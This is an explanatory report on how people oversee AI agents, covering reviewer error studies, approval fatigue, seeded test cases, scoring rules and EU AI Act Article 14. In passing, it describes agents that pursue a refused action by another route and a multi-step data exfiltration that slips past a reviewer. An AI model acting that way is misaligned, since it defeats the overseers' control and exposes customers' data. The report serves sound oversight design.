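The best evidence on what reviewers miss comes from three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In each study, 12 employees of a large technology company reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

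In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list a website's tuna appetizers, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the appetizer task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

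The aquarium errors were easy to overlook. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log that recorded three items going into the cart when there were only two.

The second study tried three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a "specification", which combined a checklist of requirements for the answer with a list of assumptions the agent had made. People recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per task. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

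For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the agent's full trace, with highlights and links to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They judged four with this display and four with a display resembling the original. They could search the web, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

| | Original display | New display |
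|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the percentages and averages in the article. They show that people caught the same number of errors with each display. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because nobody rejected a right answer with the new display.

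Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds sooner with the new display. The typical spread of individual times was about 62 seconds, which gives a g of −0.65 after the correction. The effect was 0.18 for accuracy and 0.85 for confidence after missing an error.

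These numbers are all imprecise. The −0.65 is based on 13 caught errors with each display, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to twice that size. The range for the effect on confidence is 0.01 to 1.88. A larger study might also find that people catch a few more or a few fewer errors with the new display.

If the confidence result holds up, the new display made people's calibration worse. With the original display, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. An organisation could therefore have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, people were about equally sure either way, so this method would not have worked.

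The new display had no map, characters or score, but like AgentCraft's review bundles, it organized the evidence for a busy reader. These results therefore concern smooth displays in general, and it is unknown whether a game theme would make the problem worse.

### Why a sensible process misled people

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical". For the aquarium, the logical steps are to find the prices of a pass and a day ticket, multiply the ticket price by four for the four visits, and compare. An agent can do all of that and still give the wrong answer because it guessed one price.

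A sensible-looking process is useful evidence that an answer is right only if it is less common among wrong answers than right ones. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and its process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who sees a sensible process should raise their estimate of the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 54%. Capable agents probably make this problem worse, since they seldom do anything that looks foolish.

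Reviewers could do better by checking the facts an answer depends on. The flowchart discouraged this by showing the agent's steps without most of the detail, which may be why people caught the fewest errors with it. But detail alone wasn't enough. Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, and some felt lost with the specification because they couldn't see how the agent had reached its answer.

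The ticks on the checklist may explain some of the extra confidence in the third study. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. The ticks presented the agent's opinion of its own work as if someone had checked it. Review bundles could have the same weakness if the agents supply the reasons and choose the screenshots.

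### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans.

People with a 97% approval rate may still be reviewing carefully. If only one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Rejected plans don't prove that people are careful, because someone may turn down a safe plan just because they want something else.

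Seeded cases, which are test items with known answers, are more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts.

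Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The drop from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, though the people who had answered 50 prompts by then may have clicked quickly from the start. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obvious.

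People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one condition, 34 people without a software background approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, about 8 seconds each. They blocked 60% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly 1.8.

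Yan's experiment does not show that 8 seconds is enough for every request. It included only 18 actions, and participants had good reason to stay alert because more than a third were ones to block. The prompts also described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved.

Coding agents' prompts are often much harder to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in working products show only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code is in the file. A reviewer can't learn more about what that command will do by studying the prompt for longer.

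*YOLO Your Files* traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). People may turn prompts off because the prompts tell them so little. The paper also mentions sessions with hundreds of prompts.

Experienced users of AI agents are less likely to approve each step. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

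That may be a sensible strategy, but it is harder to follow with many agents. The user now has to notice a bad action as it happens, instead of finding it waiting in a queue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, since they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

### Twenty agents, thirty seconds

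Suppose one person oversees 20 agents, and each asks for approval every 10 minutes. Two requests arrive every minute, leaving 30 seconds for each. That assumes the requests are evenly spaced and the overseer never takes a break or does any other work.

The table compares this with the time people took in the experiments. The last column is the number of agents one person could handle at that speed if each agent asked every 10 minutes.

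| Task | Average time | Result | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or deny one everyday action (Yan) | 8 s | Blocked 60% of unrequested actions | 75 |
| Look up one fact in a trace, AgentGUI (Zhao and colleagues) | 90 s | 93% correct | 6 |
| Look up one fact in a trace, plain viewer (Zhao and colleagues) | 145 s | 80% correct | 4 |
| Judge a finished task from its whole trace (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 221–233 s | Caught 54% of wrong answers | 2 |

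Thirty seconds is plenty of time to review a simple request in plain language, but far too little to review a whole trace. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a single task for Claude generates about 3,200 words. At the average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute, an overseer would need more than 13 minutes to read them all and could read only 119 in 30 seconds.

Most requests don't need a full review. In a 10-minute round of 20 requests, an overseer who spends 8 seconds on each of 18 has almost four minutes for each of the other two, but this works only if the overseer picks the right two.

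An overseer who spent almost four minutes on every request would take about 77 minutes to get through all 20 agents. Each agent would work for 10 minutes and then wait for more than an hour. If the console limited the time to veto each action, most actions would go ahead before the overseer had looked at them. Either way, a manager who measured only output would see the careful overseer as the problem.

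Fatigue makes the 30 seconds less useful. At two requests a minute, the overseer would answer 50 in the first 25 minutes. In Anthropic's test, people who had answered that many caught only about one dangerous command in 20. Refusing a request can also add to the queue, because agents often look for another way to do the same thing. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, watched the agent continue another way, and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit.

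Most people who run several agents stay well below 20. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers, most of whom worked with two to four sessions at once. One described handing small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions, but the most any of the others had ever run was eight. Developers quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) describe running three to eight.

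A game-like console could help someone supervising 20 agents if it made the two risky requests stand out. A flashing icon usually means only that an agent is waiting. Even the full text of a request may not be enough because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. Suppose an agent copies the customer list into a folder called "report", which needs no approval because it only moves a file. Twenty minutes later, the agent asks to upload the folder to a shared drive, and the overseer approves the harmless-looking request in 8 seconds.

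## Designing consoles, scores and feedback for people who oversee AI agents

The overseer who approved that upload may have been conscientious, since nothing on the console gave them a reason to look for the customer list. A designer could change what the score rewards, add test cases, slow down the riskiest approvals, make overseers explain their decisions, or show them what became of the actions they stopped. Each change takes time or reduces goodwill. Most of the evidence comes from airports, hospitals and laboratories, where the work only partly resembles reviewing AI agents.

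### Scoring decisions and estimates

Points for throughput reward people for ending their checks too soon, so the score should depend on errors instead. The simplest version sets penalties in proportion to the real harm of each error, for example by deducting 100 points for a harmful approval and 1 for a needless block. People then score best by using the correct threshold calculated earlier, which is to block an action when its probability of being harmful exceeds a value just under 1%.

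Some evidence suggests that such a score would change what people find. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. A large penalty for missing harmful actions may therefore only partly offset their rarity.

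A score for decisions does not show how sure the overseer was. To measure that, the console can ask for the probability that an action is harmful and apply the Brier score, a penalty equal to

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not. Suppose an overseer privately thinks there is a 20% chance of harm. The table shows the average penalty for four possible answers, along with the penalty from a cruder rule that uses the plain gap between the answer and the outcome.

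| Stated probability | Average Brier penalty | Average penalty from the plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.183 | 0.23 |
| 20% (honest) | 0.160 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.50 |

The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so overseers get the lowest average penalty by reporting what they believe. If an overseer believes the probability is p and reports q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, an overseer who believed the probability was below 50% would do best by reporting 0% and hiding the doubt.

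The Brier score works only if someone finds out what the outcome was. If people discover just one in ten harmful approvals, an action with a 20% chance of harm will be recorded as harmful only 2% of the time, and reviewers will score best on average by answering 2%. An organisation should therefore calculate the score only on cases with known answers.

The Brier score also barely penalizes errors among small probabilities, which is a problem when the decision threshold is near 1%. An overseer who says 0.2% about an action with a 2% chance of harm will wrongly approve it, yet the average penalty is less than 2% higher than for answering 2%. Under the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, it is about 29% higher. However, the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so the console would have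 to set a lowest permitted answer.

Few people would put up with typing a percentage 200 times a day. Asking for one only on the riskier requests, with half a dozen buttons instead of a text box, would probably give enough information. An overseer can be well calibrated without catching any errors, as Overseer A showed, so the Brier score should accompany a count of caught errors, not replace it.

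### Test cases, as used in airport screening

Both scores need cases with known answers. Airports have created such cases for years with a system called threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. If it had, the screener examines the image of the bag again with the planted item removed.

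*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added an image of a threat to the X-rays of 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with those of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items, and those who did better on planted images also did better on real items. By a rough calculation from the article's model, a screener one standard deviation above average would find about 85%.

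The same method could work for AI agents. If an overseer handles 200 reviews a day and 2% of them are seeded cases, the overseer gets four tests a day, or 80 in 20 working days. If the overseer catches 70% of those, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/80) ≈ 0.10), so the true catch rate is plausibly between 60% and 80%.

A month of tests is therefore enough to spot someone who catches very little, but not to rank colleagues. Narrowing the margin to 5 points for one person would take about 320 tests, or four months. A team of ten would complete 800 tests in one month, with a margin of about 3 points, so a manager can learn much sooner whether a new console has changed the team's catch rate.

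Buser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by estimating reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects skill rather than luck. About 100 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score affects someone's job. Reaching 0.9 took 357 tests per person in the first half-year and 728 in the last, when no screener had seen that many. Some airports nevertheless reward or penalise screeners for their results.

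More tests became necessary because the average catch rate had passed 90%, which left little room for screeners' scores to differ. The data don't show whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images, which was possible because the airport replaced as few as 10% of them each year.

Visible flaws can also make planted images easier to detect. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 professional screeners searched images taken from an airport's own system. About one in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or one lying at an odd angle beside a neatly aligned laptop and belt. Only the odd angles made threats easier to find. The researchers estimate that without them the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%,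 a small distortion.

It could be much larger for AI agents if the seeded cases are crude. For example, a request to delete payroll records would stand out if it came from an agent resizing a logo. A better method is to take a real request and change one detail, such as the recipient of an email or the contents of a folder. Riz à Porta and colleagues similarly found fewer flaws when the system added threats to a packed bag than to loose items in a tray, presumably because a threat has more to blend in with in a packed bag.

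The console must also stop planted requests from reaching the agent's tools, so that approving one does nothing. It also needs harmless planted requests that look suspicious, so that the organisation can count false alarms as well as misses, which was not possible with the airport's data.

### Do more errors keep people alert?

Seeding targets might improve overseers' work as well as measure it. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Adding targets should in principle prevent some of those misses.

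In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for rare letters among similar ones. In some blocks, the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and told students afterwards where it was. In one experiment, students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets in those blocks, compared with 68.0% without the extra displays, and false alarms did not change significantly.

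But when students had to find either a T or an O and the extra displays contained only one of these, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at letters resembling the target they had recently seen most often, rather than looking at more of the display before giving up. Similarly, if all of an overseer's seeded cases involve deleted files, the overseer may get better at spotting deletions but not leaked data.

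The experiment also used far more seeding than a workplace would, with extra displays that doubled the share containing a target from 20% to 40%. In the example of 200 daily reviews, if 1% of the real actions are harmful, four seeded cases raise the share of harmful cases from 1% to about 3%. That increase is too small to rely on to keep people alert.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, are more sceptical. They compared two ways of using the same amount of labour on simulated scans. In one, two people read every scan. In the other, one person read each scan but also saw many planted targets, which raised the share of scans with a target from 4% to 44%. With realistic-looking tumours, the planted targets led people to find more real ones but also to raise more false alarms, and their ability to tell scans with tumours from scans without them was about the same.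 Each condition had only 13 or 14 first readers, but the result suggests that heavy seeding may mainly make people more willing to report a target, which is useful only if they were too reluctant before.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in several earlier experiments, people missed more rare targets, or leaned further towards saying "absent", when they received feedback after every item. This is probably because hearing "correct" after each harmless item reminds people how rare targets are. A game-like console that plays a pleasant chime for each cleared request could have the same effect. Airport screeners get feedback only when they press the button to flag an item or miss a planted one, which seems a better model.

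Seeded cases have another weakness. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see threats only when the system plants them may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the system planted nothing in it. This is a reason to keep running covert tests. For AI agents, the equivalent would be for a colleague to occasionally give a real agent, in a sealed environment, instructions that lead it to attempt something harmful.

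### Deciding before the machine does

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a machine's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring a doctor to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. A console can do this by making people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. If the two differ, they have a reason to look again.

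Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such designs in *To Trust or to Think*. People relied less on wrong suggestions than they did when the AI's suggestions came with only explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Explanations seem to be a weak safeguard. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

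Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing made automation bias worse. Committing to an answer first can help only if people can form a useful view without the AI, because otherwise they have little to compare with its answer.

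The console has to show the overseer an AI agent's proposed action, but it can at first hide the agent's explanation and any automated verdict on the risk. The overseer would read the user's instructions and the action, estimate the chance of harm, and only then see the explanation and the verdict. This order might have helped the reviewers who approved wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed logical, though nobody has tested it on them.

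Locking the approve button for ten seconds is a poor way to make people check carefully, because they can wait without looking. Chen and Howe's review of earlier work indicates that an enforced delay prevents slips of the finger in easy searches but does not reduce misses in difficult ones. An undo key would deal with slips without making people wait.

Whether to force an extra step should also depend on the stakes. Suppose the step takes one minute and raises the chance of catching a harmful action from 50% to 60%. If 1% of actions of a certain kind are harmful, the step prevents one harmful approval per 1,000 reviews. It is therefore worthwhile only if a harmful approval is worse than losing 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, of work. Requiring the step for all 200 daily reviews would take more than three hours, while requiring it for only the riskiest ten would take ten minutes.

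The usual complaint about friction is that people find ways around it. Some users of AI agents, for example, let them act without asking. An overseer who can't turn off a required estimate may click "5%" every time. Requiring estimates for only a few requests a day should reduce the temptation, and seeded cases would expose the habit, because a person who clicks without thinking will give the same estimate for harmful and harmless actions.

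The designer must also decide who controls how long people work without a break. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport screeners' catch rate under a high workload had dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster. The European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says that little is known about how their performance changes over time.

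*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) found that radiologists reading mammograms mostly got better over a session. One possible explanation it gives is that they could look at each image for as long as they needed, whereas radar blips and the targets in classic vigilance experiments disappear. If so, removing the countdown from a veto-style console might help a tired overseer more than making the display entertaining.

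### Having to explain a decision

Automatic warnings on a console can lead people to miss events that the system doesn't flag. Skitka measured this in *Automation*, a report for NASA, with 80 students who tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

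The aid was still useful overall. People who had it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it. But people who relied on it were poorly placed to catch the events it missed. Yet users underestimated its reliability, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Warning overseers that a risk detector is imperfect may therefore do little good. Some seeded cases should be harmful actions that the detector does not flag.

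Making people answer for their decisions may help more. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a flight-simulation study that Cummings cites, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that accountability helped when people had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

The result did not fully carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots flew a simulator with a modern computerised cockpit, and telling them that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instruction adds nothing. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots tend to feel accountable rather than because feeling accountable made them careful.

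The easiest way to hold overseers accountable on a console is to have them write one sentence explaining each high-stakes decision and have a colleague read a random sample every week. If the colleague reviews only harmful actions that got through, overseers can avoid criticism by blocking everything, including harmless actions. The sample should therefore include blocks as well as approvals, and the colleague should judge each reason before learning how the decision turned out.

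Accountability also requires the power to act. An overseer who has 30 seconds per request, a display that hides the relevant file and no way to ask a question can say little in a weekly review except that there was no time. If managers respond with blame, the overseer will block more requests and choose words more carefully, but will not judge requests any better.

### Seeing an effect or earning points

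Designers use points partly to make dull work bearable, and oversight can be very dull. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades.

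*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up study of people doing such work in a real setting. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI teaching assistant that chatted with 159 students about their exercises. Each week, every tutor read at least five anonymous conversations and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

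The tutors could manage the workload, but they found the task repetitive, "boring" and "like a chore". Above all, they could not tell whether their comments had any effect. One tutor called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Tutors also disagreed about what counted as a fault, and were sometimes inconsistent in their own judgments, because nobody had told them exactly how the assistant was supposed to behave.

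In the ninth week, the researchers let tutors choose conversations with a filter, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other, message students, and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also rewrote the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments, so that it explained less and gave away fewer answers.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | Tutors valued the control and found the work less monotonous |
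| Sharing with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Comments on tutors' own feedback | Welcome, but one tutor wanted them faster and more often |
| Saving for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to get advice from colleagues |
| Messages to students | Let tutors respond directly, but students could not reply |
| One revision of the assistant | Gave the work more meaning, but doubts about impact persisted |

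On the questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported feeling more competent at the task after the changes, and the eighth reported no difference. The tutors still doubted their impact because their comments had changed the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that this was a fault in the oversight arrangement, which a better screen could not fix. Someone in charge also had to decide what the assistant ought to do, since a screen could not settle that.

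The study was small, the tutors used the new version for only about three weeks, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone caught more of the assistant's mistakes. A change that makes the work more pleasant can also make oversight worse. Tutors liked the filter partly because it led them to more stimulating conversations, but the worst errors may be in dull ones. An organisation that offers a filter should still assign part of the queue at random or by risk.

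Kunar and colleagues found evidence that a task's meaning affects errors. They had people with no medical training look for cancers in mammograms. Before starting, 20 people read a neutral description of breast screening, and 20 read a more emotive one that stressed how missed cancers and wrong diagnoses harm patients. The second group missed fewer cancers and spent longer on the healthy images. It showed no increase in false alarms, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest rise. Kunar and colleagues attribute the improvement to a greater readiness to say "cancer".

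Motivating people with false feedback worked less well. In another of these experiments, researchers falsely told people that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. Those people missed fewer cancers than a group with no feedback, but they raised more false alarms and their sensitivity did not improve. When the false feedback covered both kinds of error, people raised more false alarms and missed just as many cancers. A red banner about missed errors may therefore lead overseers to raise more false alarms without making them better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

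Feedback about the real effects of a decision teaches overseers more than points do. Suppose an overseer blocks an agent from emailing a price list to the wrong client. Ten points and a badge show the overseer that the block was scored as correct. If the overseer receives a note two days later explaining that the list contained confidential discounts and that the company has now removed the agent's access to that folder, the overseer also learns why the block mattered and what similar cases might look like. Overseers also can't get more of these notes by rushing.

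Points are immediate and frequent, which gives them an advantage over news about impact, since a week may pass without a harmful action. News about impact can also mislead if it covers only successes, so a report on the disasters overseers prevented should also cover their needless blocks, such as delaying a colleague's harmless job by a day. No study here compared a group given points with a group given news of their real effect on the same task, so the case for impact news rests more on what it tells overseers than on any measured advantage.

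### One approval screen, redesigned

In the earlier example, the overseer's console shows only one line of text, stating that the agent wants to upload the folder "report" to a shared drive.

The redesigned screen shows the user's original instruction at the top: "Prepare a summary of last quarter's sales for the regional managers." Below it, the screen shows in plain words what will happen if the overseer approves. The agent will copy three files to a drive that 212 people can open. One file, which the agent put in the folder 20 minutes ago, lists 4,800 customers and their email addresses. Deleting the files later will not remove copies that people have already downloaded. The console takes these facts from its own record of the files, because the agent's account might leave something out.

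The approve key does nothing at first, because the action exposes personal data and can't be fully undone. The overseer first estimates the chance of harm by pressing one of six buttons. The console then shows the agent's explanation, which is that the managers may want to look up individual customers. The overseer can change the estimate, but the console keeps the first one. The overseer can approve the request, block it, ask the agent a question, remove the customer list and approve the rest, or pass the request to a colleague. There is no countdown, and the agent can work on something else while it waits.

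If the request was a seeded case, the overseer finds out straight away and sees which detail gave it away. If it was real, the overseer gets a note once someone has established what the upload would have done. The screen has no running score. Once a month, the overseer gets a private report with the number of seeded cases caught, the number of harmless ones blocked, the margin of error on both and a comparison of estimates with outcomes.

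This might take a minute or more instead of 8 seconds, so the console should require it only for the few requests that justify the time. An ordinary request, such as editing a file that the agent can restore, would still take one keystroke. The weak point is the software that classifies requests as ordinary. If it had failed to detect the customer list, the upload would have needed only one keystroke, and the overseer would have had even less reason than before to suspect it. The designer should therefore put seeded cases among the ordinary requests too.

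### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including through suitable interfaces. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

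"High-risk" covers particular uses, such as selecting job applicants, assessing students and deciding who gets credit. An agent that ranks applicants would normally fall under Article 14, while one that tidies up a company's website would not. Faas and colleagues note that the law may require oversight of an AI teaching assistant if it helps grade students.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or time per review. A console could explain automation bias on its opening screen and provide a large stop button, yet its overseer could still approve each case in 4 seconds. A regulator could object because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but would need evidence, most directly from the overseer's results on seeded cases.

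Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for most high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies can check the timetable in the amended text of Article 113 before relying on either set of dates.
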